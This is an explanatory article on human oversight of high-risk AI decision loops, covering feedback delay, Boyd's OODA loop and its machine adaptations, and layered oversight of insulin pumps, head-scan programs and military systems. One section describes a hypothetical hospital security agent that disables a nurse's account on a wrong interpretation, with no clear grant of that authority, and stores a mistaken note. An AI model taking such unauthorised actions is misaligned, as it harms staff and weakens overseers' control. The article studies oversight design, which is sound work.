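# Human oversight of high-risk AI decision loops

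## Decision loops, high-risk AI and the purpose of human oversight

A decision loop is a repeating cycle of taking in information, interpreting it, choosing and acting, in which the results of each action feed the next round. A nurse adjusting a drip and an engineer balancing a power grid both run decision loops. AI systems now carry out some or all of these steps in hospitals, control rooms, banks and armed forces, often faster than a person can follow. Human oversight aims to keep people able to notice when such a system goes wrong and to respond. The subject draws on control engineering, psychology and military thought. Its best-known model, the observe-orient-decide-act (OODA) loop, came from the American air force colonel John Boyd.

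### Feedback and delay

A household thermostat is one of the smallest decision loops. It measures the room's temperature, compares it with the setting, and switches the heating on or off. The heating changes the temperature, and the next measurement picks up the change. Engineers call this return of results feedback, and it lets a thermostat cope with an open window that nobody planned for. A heater on a timer has no feedback, so it runs for the same length of time on a mild day as on a freezing one.

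Radiators stay hot for a while after the boiler shuts off. If a thermostat set to 20 degrees shuts off the boiler only when the room reaches 20, the leftover heat warms the room past that temperature, which engineers call overshoot. A good thermostat therefore shuts off the boiler a little early.

With a driver, much of the delay sits in the person. The AA's *Drivers overestimate stopping distances* (2026) reprints the official British figures, in which a car at 70 mph travels 21 metres before braking even begins, and 9 metres at 30 mph. Those distances assume a reaction time of 0.67 seconds. According to Brake's *stopping distances*, a page from the road-safety charity, the Transport Research Laboratory reviewed the literature and put the average at 1.5 seconds. At 70 mph that comes to about 47 metres. (The drivers whom the AA polled guessed 48, which the AA counts as an overestimate.)

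A late brake at least pushes in the right direction. Delay can also turn the corrections themselves into the problem, and Frank (2018), in *Control Theory Tutorial*, shows how with a very simple model. Some quantity $x$ moves towards a target $r$ at a rate proportional to the remaining gap, but the loop works from where $x$ stood $\delta$ time units ago:

$$\dot{x}(t) = k\,[\,r(t) - x(t-\delta)\,]$$

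The gain $k$ sets how strongly the loop corrects. With no delay, $x$ settles smoothly at the target. With $k = 5$ and a delay of 0.25, $x$ swings around the target and the swings die away. With the same gain and a delay of 0.33, the swings grow. When $x$ reaches the target, the loop keeps pushing because it is still responding to an earlier reading, taken when $x$ was short of the target. By the time the overshoot registers, $x$ is well past the target, and the correction back is also too strong.

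The swings fade when $k$ times $\delta$ is below $\pi/2$, or about 1.57, and grow when it is above. (The two delays above give 1.25 and 1.65.) The more strongly a loop corrects, the shorter the delay it can tolerate, so a committee that meets once a month can steer a school's budget but not a car.

Remote driving shows the effect in a more practical setting. In *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency*, Khalil and Kwon (2026) had a program steer a simulated car at 30 km/h from a delayed video feed. With no added delay, the program completed all thirty runs. It completed 93% with a delay of 75 milliseconds, 50% with 150 milliseconds and 37% with 225 milliseconds. At that speed a car covers less than two metres in 225 milliseconds, but this was enough to cause failures because the program was steering by a lane position the car had already left,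 and each correction overshot into the next. When Khalil and Kwon also delayed the steering commands by 100 milliseconds, completion fell to 10%. The program did not try to predict and the roads had no other traffic, so I would not apply these thresholds to real cars.

 The drop is steep, though: a little delay did almost no harm, and twice as much ruined half the runs.

Delay causes trouble for human operators too. In *A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles* (2026), an operator changed lanes with a real vehicle at 1.2 metres per second, a slow walk. With half a second of delay and no technical help, the inner wheel ended up 15 centimetres over the lane border on a banked road. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) reports steering delays of up to 750 milliseconds and describes its system as safe only below 20 km/h.

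Slowing down is also the ordinary driver's remedy. Under The Highway Code's *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders*, drivers should keep to a speed at which they can stop within the distance they can see to be clear, leave a gap of at least two seconds on fast roads, and try to anticipate what pedestrians will do. These precautions give a slow corrector more time to act, though most of them require driving more slowly.

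### What makes an AI system high-risk

An AI system is high-risk when its failure or misuse could do severe, widespread or irreversible harm to people's health, safety or rights. Official definitions are similar. *Risk levels*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, mentions serious harm from malfunction or misuse, and *Article 7* of the EU AI Act covers health, safety and fundamental rights. Assessors using the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA*, a method for judging the effects of AI on human rights, consider the scale, scope, probability and reversibility of a harm.

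Reversibility matters especially in a decision loop because the loop corrects its mistakes in later rounds, which it cannot do when the harm is irreversible.

The risk of an AI system depends on its use as much as on its software. A speech-to-text program poses little risk when it takes the minutes of a meeting, but much more when an employer uses its output to rank job applicants. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight that grew out of a seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and others, includes hiring among its cases. In its example, an AI system transcribes recorded interviews and scores each applicant's fit from 0 to 100. Poor sound causes transcription errors, more of them for applicants whose first language is not English, and these errors can lower their scores. The harm is not physical, but the same fault can recur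 across thousands of applications. Feedback is also limited, because the employer learns how the people it hired perform but never how the rejected applicants would have done.

Automated insulin delivery for people with type 1 diabetes carries a more immediate danger. A sensor tracks glucose, and an algorithm adjusts the background flow of insulin from a pump, often while the wearer sleeps. Too much insulin can cause seizures or unconsciousness, and too little can lead to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood.

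In air traffic control, AI tools forecast traffic 20 to 30 minutes ahead, predict collisions and recommend new flight paths. A recommendation can resolve one conflict and create another, and the controller cannot stop the aircraft in flight while someone investigates.

### What oversight is, and what it can achieve

Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law requires it. Because oversight is deliberate, an organisation has to give someone the job and train them for it, so a clerk who happens to spot an odd result does not count. Monitoring means comparing the system's behaviour with a standard. Intervening can mean correcting an output, halting a process, passing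 a case on or sending the system back for retraining. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) also includes delegating the intervention to somebody else.

Organisations most easily leave out the overseer's power to intervene. A radiologist who can see that a program has misread a scan, but cannot change the report, can only observe the error. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control where people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, which a person's presence alone does not guarantee. They also treat oversight itself as a feedback loop in which the overseer watches, assesses the risk, decides, acts, and then watches the result. An overseer can therefore act too late or overcorrect, just as a remote driver can.

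They describe three things oversight can achieve, each more demanding than the one before. The least demanding is handover, in which a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. For example, if the insulin pump loses contact with its sensor, an alarm sounds and the wearer goes back to measuring and dosing by hand. The wearer needs to know the current situation, such as how much earlier insulin is still active, but does not have to notice that something is wrong.

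A person who has to detect an error does not have that help. The system keeps running and its output looks normal, so the person has to notice that the output is wrong and decide whether to override it. For example, a sleeper who lies on a glucose sensor can cause a falsely low reading, and the pump may then cut insulin when the body needs it. If an alarm sounds, it will be for low glucose, not for a bad sensor. Success depends on whether the error leaves a visible trace, whether this particular person can recognise it, and whether a useful remedy exists.

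Synergy, the most demanding aim, means that the person and the machine together do better than either would alone. The overseer must correct the wrong outputs without changing the right ones, and a hypothetical example shows how hard that is. Suppose a program reads 1,000 head scans for bleeding and gets 50 wrong. A radiologist checks them all and corrects 30 of the 50 errors, but also overrules the program on 40 scans that it had read correctly. The hospital ends up with 60 errors, ten more than the program would have made alone. If she still corrects 30 errors, she helps only if she wrongly overrules fewer than 30 of the 950 correct readings. If a better program makes just 10 errors and she corrects 6, she helps only if she wrongly overrules no more than 5 of the 990 correct readings. For synergy, the pair must also make fewer errors than she would alone.

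A plain count of errors treats all mistakes alike, but a missed bleed is usually much worse than an unnecessary second look. A hospital might reasonably accept 60 milder errors over 50 that include more missed bleeds.

The ranking also does not account for the time available. Taking over a car within two seconds may well be harder than finding an error in a report given a whole afternoon.

### Where to place control

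Designers have to choose where in the loop to place human control, because checking every step slows the loop to a human pace and checking none leaves the person unable to correct it. The choice can differ within a single device. If an insulin pump adjusts its flow every five minutes, a wearer who had to approve each change would make 96 decisions in an eight-hour night. In the systems that Gaube and colleagues describe, the algorithm controls the background flow and relies on the wearer at mealtimes, when they are awake and know what they are eating. The wearer can suspend the automation at any moment. Clinicians review the accumulated records, routinely every quarter, and change the settings.

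In hiring, the pressure comes from the number of interviews rather than urgency, since an extra day rarely harms an applicant. Managers have little use for the score if they watch every interview in full, but they need to watch some to tell which scores to distrust.

Human oversight can slow decisions, and the delay is sometimes a safety risk itself. In an emergency head scan, for example, a late diagnosis can do as much damage as a wrong one.

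The other is reliable knowledge. Human review often improves what people and machines together believe, but the radiologist in the example left more false readings on file than the program had produced, and a slow check can mean acting on outdated information. A faulty sensor also corrupts the system's display, so an overseer who sees only that display may not notice the fault. Epistemic security is how well the whole arrangement keeps its beliefs reliable, even under error, overload or deception. The wearer of an insulin pump who doubts a reading can get an independent one by pricking a finger, though this takes a minute or so and the wearer has to be awake.

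## The OODA loop and its adaptations to machines

John Boyd's OODA loop puts interpretation, which Boyd called orientation, at the centre of decision-making. A thermostat can compare two numbers without interpreting them, but a radar screen needs interpreting, as does a head scan, whether a radiologist or a program reads it. Boyd (1927–1997) flew F-86 fighters in the Korean War, taught air combat and later advised the Pentagon.

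Bryant (2003) recounts in *Critique, Explore, Compare, and Adapt (CECA)* that Boyd was puzzled by the Korean War, where American F-86 pilots kept beating MiG-15s although the MiG was technically the better aircraft. Boyd attributed this to the F-86's clearer cockpit view and fully hydraulic controls, which let its pilots notice changes and respond to them sooner. After a few manoeuvres, they were usually in a position to fire before the opponent could react.

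Boyd taught through talks and slides and published little. According to Richards's *Boyd's OODA Loop* (2020), he went about twenty years without defining the loop, and informally described it as four steps in a circle: observe, orient, decide, act. Most people still know it in that form. Boyd's own diagram came near the end of his life, in a four-slide briefing of 28 June 1995 that the editors of *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* added to his collected work.

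### The sketch of 1995

In Boyd's loop, observation draws on outside information, unfolding circumstances and interaction with the environment. For a paramedic driving an ambulance on a winter night, the dispatcher's messages are outside information, and the snow starting to fall is an unfolding circumstance. If she brakes and the ambulance skids, she learns from her interaction with the environment, because her braking helped cause the skid.

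Orientation gives the observations meaning. The diagram in Boyd's *Discourse* divides it into five components: genetic heritage, cultural traditions, previous experiences, new information, and analyses and synthesis. The driver's reflexes count as heritage, her service's attitude to risk as culture, her earlier winters as experience, and the skid as new information. Boyd used "analysis and synthesis" to mean taking a familiar picture apart and building another from the pieces. In his favourite image, retold in Richards and Rivera's *The OODA Loop and Lean*, someone separates skis, an outboard motor, bicycle handlebars and tank treads from the things they belong to and combines them into a snowmobile.

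Decision is also labelled "hypothesis", and action is labelled "test". For example, the driver guesses that the council has gritted a side road and turns into it to find out. Both steps feed back to observation. The psychologist Leslie Blaha points out in *Interactive OODA Processes for Operational Joint Human-Machine Intelligence* that action has no other direct way back, so its results can affect later decisions only after orientation interprets them. If the driver skids on ice but blames a worn tyre, they will keep driving too fast for the conditions.

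Boyd drew two more arrows out of orientation and labelled both "implicit guidance and control". One runs straight to action and bypasses decision, as when an experienced driver steers into a skid before she has had time to decide. The other runs back to observation and guides what she looks for, such as shiny patches on the road after the skid. Richards argues that in a conflict most actions should follow directly from orientation, without explicit commands.

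In *OODA Loops in Cyberspace*, Zager and Zager (2017) call this direct route the use of a repertoire. The slower route through hypothesis and test produces new repertoires. A repertoire is quick, but an opponent can learn it. For example, Cold War submarines followed one another from directly behind, where water churned by the lead submarine's propeller made its sonar work badly. Soviet captains made evasive turns to shake off followers, but they tended to turn on a regular schedule. American captains learned the schedule and tracked them for long periods.

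In a well-known objection to the OODA loop, the British officer Jim Storr, whom Richards quotes, worked out how long one turn would take an army division. If planning needs at least 12 hours and execution 24, a turn takes 36 hours, yet divisions in the Gulf War reacted much faster. Storr concluded that armies observe, orient and act all the time and decide only now and then, and that "There is no OODA loop." He is right about the circle, but the 1995 sketch allows for what he describes, because nothing in it has to wait for a complete turn.

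The difference between the circle and the sketch also matters for oversight. In the circle, every action passes through "decide", so a person who approves every decision approves every action. That doesn't hold in the sketch, where much of the action bypasses that step. For example, an ambulance service can require a driver to ask before she changes route, but not before she steers into a skid. For the skid, the service has to rely on training, which shapes her orientation in advance.

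### Speed and disorientation

Boyd told audiences that, to win, they should work at a faster tempo than their adversaries or, better still, get inside the adversary's loop. He listed acting less conspicuously and less regularly alongside acting more quickly. The purpose of speed was to leave the opponent unable to make sense of events. In the popular account, the side that completes its loop faster wins, but Richards maintains that Boyd never claimed speed alone gave a decisive advantage.

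Zager and Zager illustrate this with Operation Bolo, from the Vietnam War. North Vietnamese ground controllers recognised raids by American F-105 bombers from their radar signatures and radio traffic, and sent up MiGs in response. Brigadier General Robin Olds fitted fighters with electronics that imitated the bombers, flew them along bombing routes and had the pilots use bomber call signs. He also stationed fighters along the MiGs' lines of retreat. The controllers mistook the fighters for bombers and sent up MiGs, which met superior aircraft and suffered heavy losses. Because Olds knew how the controllers would interpret what they saw, he did not need to decide faster than they did. An automated controller that recognised raids by the same signs would only have sent the MiGs up sooner.

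*Speed versus Quickness*, a commentary on Boyd, presents a thought experiment in which each side has one advantage. Side B has the faster loop, but only side A can monitor how its opponent understands the situation. A controls the pace and keeps the initiative, but if it fails to press its advantage, B's speed may let B recover.

Slower decisions can shorten the whole job. Richards cites research on car design in which a company saved time by making sure it never had to revisit a decision. Boyd defined agility as the ability to move from one orientation to another, a definition Richards and Rivera take from a 1988 conference. By that definition, a machine that repeats the same misreading a thousand times a second is not agile.

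### Modules, delays and plans

Boyd's diagram does not explain how to build a system, so researchers on military command proposed more detailed versions. Blaha reviews several of them.

In 2004, Rousseau and Breton proposed the modified OODA loop, or M-OODA, which replaces Boyd's four headings with tasks: gathering data, understanding the situation, selecting an action and implementing it. Each task becomes a module with a process, a state and a control. In a coastguard radar station, for example, the data-gathering process might be a radar sweep, and the state would be the resulting list of ships. The control would be a rule for deciding whether the list is good enough to pass on or the radar should sweep again. A programmer can write software for such a module much more easily than for a box marked "observe".

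M-OODA still leaves out time. Boyd talked a great deal about tempo, but his diagram doesn't show how long anything takes. Berndt Brehmer's dynamic OODA loop of 2005 added delays by combining Boyd's model with a feedback model that includes them. A fire chief, for example, might send two crews to a wildfire half an hour away. If reports after 10 and 20 minutes show the fire still growing and she sends two more crews each time, she will have committed six crews before any of them has poured water. Her observations are accurate and each decision looks sensible on its own, but she is overshooting, as the remote driver did with a delayed video feed. With the delay written into the model, she can see that the reports don't yet reflect any work by the crews already on the road.

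Bryant wanted to replace OODA. He objected that the loop doesn't explain how to observe or orient, or what each step is for. He also thought it makes decision-makers look reactive and seems to assume that an unbiased observer simply sees the facts. He mocked that assumption with a story about philosophers who see a white sheep from a train in Scotland. One infers that Scottish sheep are white, another that at least one is, and a third only that at least one sheep in Scotland is white on one side. He argued that people who brought no prior ideas to what they saw would never reach a useful conclusion.

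His alternative, the critique-explore-compare-adapt (CECA) loop, starts from a plan. It uses a conceptual model, which is the decision-maker's idea of how the operation should go, and a situation model, which represents how things stand now. In an electricity control room, for example, the plan for a winter evening might depend on a forecast of strong wind.

- Critique: the operators ask what would ruin the plan, and see that an early drop in the wind would.
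- Explore: they look for evidence on that point by requesting fresh readings from the wind farms. They also keep a general watch for trouble that nobody thought to ask about.
- Compare: they set the updated situation against the plan and find less wind than it requires.
- Adapt: they can ignore a small gap, start a gas plant to reach the same goal by other means, or change the goal and cut supply to some customers.

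Bryant's criticism of the assumption that observation is unbiased applies to the four-step circle, the version he illustrates. It largely doesn't apply to the 1995 sketch, where orientation already guides what people look for. His stronger contribution is separating the plan from the picture of the situation. An operator with an accurate picture of the grid can still fail to notice that the evening's plan no longer works, and in CECA somebody has the explicit task of checking.

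### A loop for machines

These revisions mostly concern human decision-makers. Blaha gives the machine its own loop, with the same arrows as Boyd's but different components in the orientation stage. Chip architecture replaces genetic heritage, and the operating system replaces cultural traditions. "Machine intelligence" replaces previous experience and covers databases, algorithms and whatever a system has learned in training. "New information" and "analysis and synthesis" keep their names, though they work very differently in a computer.

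The parallels are uneven because an operating system rarely affects how a program interprets a sensor reading, whereas culture often affects what a person sees in an event. Most of a modern system's interpretation depends on what it has learned, so the machine-intelligence component has to represent nearly everything an overseer would want to question.

The steps around this orientation run at computer speed. The machine takes in sensor data as fast as its hardware and connections allow, can make several decisions in one pass, and constantly monitors its own activity. Blaha expected most of its actions to adjust internal processes between the incoming data and a person's display, and only a few to be physical, as the insulin pump's are.

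Blaha would also add a sixth component to the machine's orientation, a set of models of the human user. A fighter jet already produces more than a thousand streams of data about its own condition. With models of the pilot, it might also predict that the pilot is about to lose consciousness from lack of oxygen, or detect stress in the pilot's voice. She considers this an advantage that only machines can have, since engineers can build a model of human reasoning into a computer but cannot program a person to reason like a computer. She acknowledges that the idea has a weakness, since a machine can reason perfectly logically from a wrong model of its user.

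### People and machines as interacting loops

A team has at least two loops, and Blaha describes two ways to connect them. In concurrent loops, the person and the machine work independently and exchange messages. Each treats a message from the other as one observation among many and takes it in on its next pass. A drone over hostile territory may work this way for hours without contact with its operator. Each side can keep its own pace, but a message may arrive late, or arrive on time and wait before it affects a decision.

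In integrated loops, the output of one loop is the input of the other. Someone managing a satellite learns its condition only through a computer, and the computer receives that person's instructions only through the controls. Blaha recommends that such a machine show the person its decisions as well as its actions, so that the person can follow its reasoning. If either the person or the machine stops participating, the integrated loop stops. The designers may let the machine continue alone, such as during a change of shift, but it will then lack any information that only a person could have provided.

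The choice affects how errors spread. A person wearing an insulin pump can check the sensor with a finger prick. A satellite operator in an integrated pair has no such check, so a faulty sensor misleads both the operator and the machine unless the designers provided a second source of data.

Blaha also attributes failures to machines, whereas most earlier writers blamed inattentive operators. She argues that a machine can lose track of the person too, by acting before an important message has arrived or by failing to anticipate what the person needs to know. Her argument is conceptual, with no experiment behind it, but it gives investigators another possible cause to examine.

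### Raska's three kinds of loop

Blaha treats the machine as a teammate. Raska's *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making* (2025), a policy note for an international commission on military AI, compares three stages as machines gradually take over the loop.

| Part | Human-driven | Technology-augmented | AI-driven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | The pilot's eyes and basic sensors | Live data from satellites, drones and radar | Predictive sensing across physical space, outer space and computer networks |
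| Orient | Training, experience and awareness of the situation | Software combines data and finds patterns | Learning systems keep updating their picture of the situation and the adversary |
| Decide | A person, guided by intuition, doctrine and rules of engagement | A person with decision aids; some automation when time is short | The machine, with limited human oversight |
| Act | By hand, through a chain of command | Semi-automated systems such as missile defence | Machine to machine, under rules set in advance |

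Vietnam-era pilots ran a human-driven OODA loop. Their radar coverage was patchy, and their Sparrow missiles succeeded less than 12% of the time. The US Navy responded in 1969 with Top Gun, a programme of realistic combat training, and the Air Force followed in 1975 with its Red Flag exercises. Both services were trying to improve the stage of the loop that Boyd called orientation.

Singapore's armed forces are testing and gradually introducing a system from the middle column, which matches weapons to targets and proposes strike options. Raska called the fully AI-driven loop largely theoretical in April 2025. In June 2026 the US Department of War launched Agent Network, whose AI agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026, *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*).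 Because commanders still receive options, Agent Network's decision stage belongs in the middle column, but its observation stage has moved well towards the right.

Few real systems fit a single column of the table. An insulin pump, for example, decides and acts alone at night but depends on its wearer at mealtimes. The table is more useful read row by row, to work out who does each part of a particular job and when.

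Raska's main worry is the "digital fog of war", in which armies inflict on themselves the confusion that Boyd wanted to cause in the enemy. This fog comes from having a great deal of information, processed too fast and by too many systems for anyone to check, rather than from the lack of information that commanders have always faced. Suppose one program labels a lorry in a satellite image as a missile launcher. A second program combines the label with intercepted radio traffic, and a third ranks the lorry high on a list of targets. The ranking may rest on one doubtful label, but the officer who sees the list has no time to trace it back through three programs, each with its own error rate.

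Existing beliefs can add to uncertainty. An AI-defence expert told Raska that analysts direct their systems according to what they have already analysed, and analyse what they already think they need to know. Boyd's loop represents this effect with an arrow from orientation to observation. Adding sensors does not help if they all point where people already expect trouble.

Enemies and criminals can exploit the same dependence. Zager and Zager describe automated container ports that identify each container by scanning its markings and radio tags. When smugglers corrupt those data, the port's software moves the wrong container. Raska shares the political scientist James Johnson's concern that automation will displace human orientation. He reasons from how the systems work and doesn't measure how often the fog has caused a mistake, so his note is better evidence that the danger exists than of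 how large it is.

### One action by a language-model agent

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. It becomes an agent when other software lets it repeatedly use tools, such as a search function or a database, to pursue a goal. Richard and colleagues describe an agent's main parts: an orchestrator that runs the cycle and breaks up tasks, the model that interprets and chooses actions, a memory that keeps information between sessions, and tools that connect the agent to everything else. They see a close parallel with Boyd's loop.

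A single action shows how far it goes. Suppose a hospital uses an agent to protect staff accounts.

In the *observe* step, a monitoring tool reports at 3:10 a.m. that a nurse's account has logged in from an unfamiliar network. The orchestrator adds the report to the model's input, along with the hospital's instructions and notes from earlier sessions.

*Orient.* The model's training supplies general knowledge of how thieves use stolen passwords, much as previous experience does for a person. Its instructions prioritize protecting patient records, and a stored note mentions a recent wave of fraudulent emails to staff. The model interprets the login as a possible theft and requests the account's recent activity. This request is an example of implicit guidance, because the model's interpretation determined what it looked at next. It finds that the account opened 40 patient records in five minutes,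 so theft now seems likely.

*Decide.* The model writes a short, structured request that names a tool for disabling accounts and the account in question.

*Act.* Ordinary software outside the model checks that the request is valid and runs it. The tool returns a message that the account is now disabled, and the message becomes the agent's next observation.

Now suppose that the nurse was covering for a colleague from home and opened the 40 records to prepare a handover. The agent's feedback accurately confirms that its command worked, but doesn't show whether the interpretation behind the command was right. The nurse can no longer open a chart, so she phones the help desk. Unless somebody tells the agent about that call, it has no reason to reconsider. It may even store a note that a thief took over the account, and use that note to interpret her next unusual login. Richard and colleagues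 warn that an agent with a memory gradually stops being the system that its testers examined, and that small variations can build up because each step's output feeds the next.

Boyd's diagram fits a language model least well where it separates orientation from decision. The model produces its interpretation and its choice by the same process of writing text, so the observer partly decides where one ends and the other begins. Decision and action are much easier to separate than they are in a pilot. The request to disable the account exists as text before anything happens, and the hospital can have its software hold that request until a person approves it. The earlier request for the account's activity would probably go through unchecked, although it largely determined what the agent came to believe.

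### How much the model can bear

Those four steps don't show whether the hospital ever allowed the agent to lock out clinical staff. Richard and colleagues criticise OODA and a newer NATO model for following one decision-maker through a sequence and leaving out the limits of authority, the relations between levels of command and the flow of information. They turn instead to Alberts and Hayes, who in 2006 described command by asking who decides what, who communicates with whom, and who knows what. Agents can change all three answers without anyone in the organisation deciding that they should. For example, the hospital's agent affects what information the on-call security officer can act on when it chooses which logs to consult.

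Blaha's interacting loops partly address this because they include multiple decision-makers and the channels between them, but they do not show who may overrule whom.

Bryant argued in 2003 that OODA is too loose to build from, and defenders of the model largely accept this criticism. Blaha calls OODA a conceptual model, not a detailed account of a process. She wants a common language in which engineers and officers can discuss people and machines together, and leaves the construction to other methods. After going through Boyd's sketch, Richards concludes that any loop that does the same things is adequate. People still use OODA's terms. In *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 1*, Murray, Annett and Giordano (2026) start from observation and orientation to extend military decision theory to operations with AI.

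The defence is sound, but it limits what anyone can claim for the model. If almost any system fits the four headings, a supplier who advertises an OODA-based product tells the buyer nothing about its delays or error rate. The model also works as a common language only if people mean the same thing by its terms. A manager who pictures the circle may believe that approving every decision gives her full control, while a colleague who knows the 1995 sketch will ask what the system does without reaching a decision and who shaped the orientation behind it. The sketch would help the hospital ask better questions, but the hospital would still have to write down separately which accounts its agent may disable without asking and how soon somebody must review a lockout.

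## Automated sub-loops and the loops that oversee them

A sub-loop is a smaller decision loop, usually automated and faster, that runs inside a larger one. The hospital's security agent runs one loop when it disables an account, and the person who later reviews its lockouts runs another, much slower one. Most high-risk systems contain several such loops. To describe a sub-loop, an engineer has to name its inputs, goal, possible actions and cycle length.

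*A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction* (Schrills and Franke, 2026) uses the example of an industrial oven. In the sub-loop, an automatic controller reads a temperature sensor, compares the reading with a set temperature and adjusts the heaters and fans, perhaps every second. The technician in charge runs a larger loop. Her goal might be to produce a batch of parts without cracks. She can smell burning, and she can change the set temperature or stop the batch. A filter that averages the last ten sensor readings is not a sub-loop, because it has no goal and chooses no actions.

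Some sub-loops are hard to spot. Schrills and Franke describe a writing assistant that searches online before it drafts a sentence, with a small loop that ends the search once it has found enough. Another loop may produce sample sentences so the user can pick a tone, and a third may recheck the spelling of a word when the model's confidence is low. The user sees the samples and the finished sentence, but not the loops that ended the search or checked the spelling.

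### Nested and interacting loops

Two loops are nested when one sets the other's goals or limits, as the technician does for the oven controller. They interact when each changes what the other observes. (Blaha's interacting loops concern how a person and a machine exchange messages, whereas this distinction concerns who has authority over whom.)

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) illustrate nested loops with a delivery company and its drivers. The company sets routes, rules and bonuses, while each driver runs the faster loop of watching the road and turning the wheel. Tighter rules keep drivers closer to the company's goals but leave them fewer ways to cope with surprises. For example, a driver who isn't allowed to leave the planned route can't go around a closed road.

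Interacting loops can get out of control even when each one stays within its limits. Suppose two trading programs, neither with authority over the other, both sell when a share price falls. Each sale by one lowers the price and triggers a sale by the other. Chin and colleagues cite the Flash Crash of 2010, in which ordinary trading algorithms entered a rapid feedback loop and briefly crashed the stock market. A regulator who knew only the cap on each program's trades could not tell how far the two could push the price together.

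Two loops can be nested and also interact. The wearer of an insulin pump can set its target, so the pump's loop is nested in theirs, but the wearer also eats, which changes the glucose that the pump measures. If glucose is falling at bedtime, the pump may cut insulin while the wearer, seeing the same reading, eats some biscuits. Either correction might have been enough alone, but together they can send glucose too high by midnight.

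### The task layer and the oversight layer

The framework by Gaube and colleagues has a task layer nested inside an oversight layer. The task layer consists of the task with its goals and risks, the AI system, any people who work with it, and the organisation's rules and procedures. The oversight layer has matching components: the job of reducing risk, any tools that support it, the people assigned to it, and the organisation's arrangements for it.

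For emergency head scans, the task layer includes the doctor who reads the scan, the hospital's protocols, and a program that marks suspicious regions and estimates the probability of bleeding. The oversight layer might include a senior radiologist who audits diagnoses and a safety officer who watches for drift (a change in the program's performance over time). It also includes their audit software and the hours the hospital sets aside for checking.

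The scheme describes roles rather than individuals, so one radiologist can both use the program and oversee it. This is realistic, but it can make oversight look more extensive on paper than it is, because a hospital that lists the same busy radiologist in both layers has not added a second reviewer.

Overseers work in a cycle of monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening. The radiologist notices that the program has marked a harmless calcium deposit as a bleed, judges that the error could lead to unnecessary treatment, decides to override the program, corrects the report, and goes on monitoring. An overseer can also decide to do nothing if the risk is small enough. Assessing risk is narrower than Boyd's orientation, since the overseer judges only whether what she has seen threatens the goals of oversight.

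Gaube and colleagues argue that oversight often needs at least three layers, each running this cycle. In *real-time* oversight, someone watches individual outputs and can change or stop them before they do harm. In *systemic* oversight, people review many cases together, perhaps weekly or monthly, and intervene in future ones by retraining the model, redesigning the display, or changing the staff's training or the task itself. *Compliance* oversight enforces laws and contracts.

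These categories of oversight overlap. Gaube and colleagues define compliance oversight as real-time monitoring, but in their radiology example regulators rely on periodic audits and reports of serious incidents. Systemic and compliance overseers may order the same remedy, such as retraining. They differ mainly in the standard they apply. A safety officer compares the program with its expected performance, while a regulator compares it with its approved use.

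### How a case moves between layers

People who find a problem they cannot fix themselves refer it to another layer. They may ask that layer to intervene, or only give it information for its own risk assessment.

Suppose the program keeps wrongly reporting bleeds in patients who have recently had brain surgery. The radiologist corrects each report, which protects each patient, and files a note. The safety officer notices a cluster of these notes and reports it to a governance committee, which bars the program from reading scans taken after surgery. The hospital also informs the vendor. If the program has departed from its approved use, a regulator can demand retraining or withdraw approval. The radiologist then receives these decisions as a new rule about which scans the program may read.

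Each move makes comparison easier but loses some detail. The safety officer can see a pattern that isn't visible in any single scan, but the total may not show which errors mattered clinically. The safety officer also relies on the radiologist's note. If the radiologist fixes the reports without telling anyone, the patients are still safe, but the program will appear to work well in the safety officer's figures.

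The outer layers can be slow for good reasons, as in Gaube and colleagues' air traffic example. Controllers report incidents to supervisors, who pass them to design, safety and legal teams and, if necessary, to regulators. Many changes to the software must run in simulation for several weeks without an incident before controllers use them. In the meantime, controllers need a remedy of their own, such as switching off the faulty function and working by hand.

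Writing these paths down can expose gaps. When Gaube and colleagues documented their hiring example, they found two designated overseers whose duties were so loosely divided that each might leave a problem to the other.

### Insulin delivery, loop by loop

The insulin pump has a faster inner loop than the head-scan program, and its outer loops are much slower. Gaube and colleagues describe the wearer's real-time oversight and the systemic oversight by clinicians and manufacturers. Medical-device regulators add another loop outside these.

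| Loop | Usual cycle | Information | Possible interventions | Faults it can catch | Faults it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dosing algorithm | A few minutes | Sensor readings, past doses, meals and exercise that the wearer enters | Change or suspend background insulin; suggest mealtime doses | Lost signal; glucose heading out of range | A plausible but false reading; an unrecorded meal; insulin that never reached the body |
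| Wearer, parent or school nurse | Several checks an hour by day; alarms at night | Display, trend arrows, active insulin, alarms, physical symptoms | Override a dose, change the target, prick a finger, turn off the automation | Readings that don't match symptoms; a blocked tube | Slow trends over weeks; a fault without an alarm during sleep |
| Clinician | Quarterly, or after an incident | Summaries of readings and doses; laboratory tests | Change the pump's settings; retrain the wearer | High glucose after most meals; frequent suspensions of insulin | A fault in progress; causes that nobody recorded, such as illness |
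| Manufacturer and regulator | Scheduled reviews, or after complaints and injuries | Logs and incident reports from many wearers | Update software, recall devices, restrict or withdraw approval | A defect shared by many devices | One wearer's unusual needs; harm that nobody reports |

A blocked tube shows why the wearer's loop is valuable. The pump records insulin as active even though none of it reaches the body. Glucose rises, but the algorithm may withhold further doses because the records show plenty of active insulin. The wearer, who feels thirsty and sees a high glucose reading next to a large figure for active insulin, can work out that the two figures don't fit weeks before the clinician sees the episode.

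The clinician is better able to notice a mealtime setting that is slightly too weak. No single reading looks alarming, and the wearer may blame each high on a large lunch, but three months of records show the same rise after most lunches. The clinician can also introduce an error, and a wrong setting affects every dose until somebody changes it.

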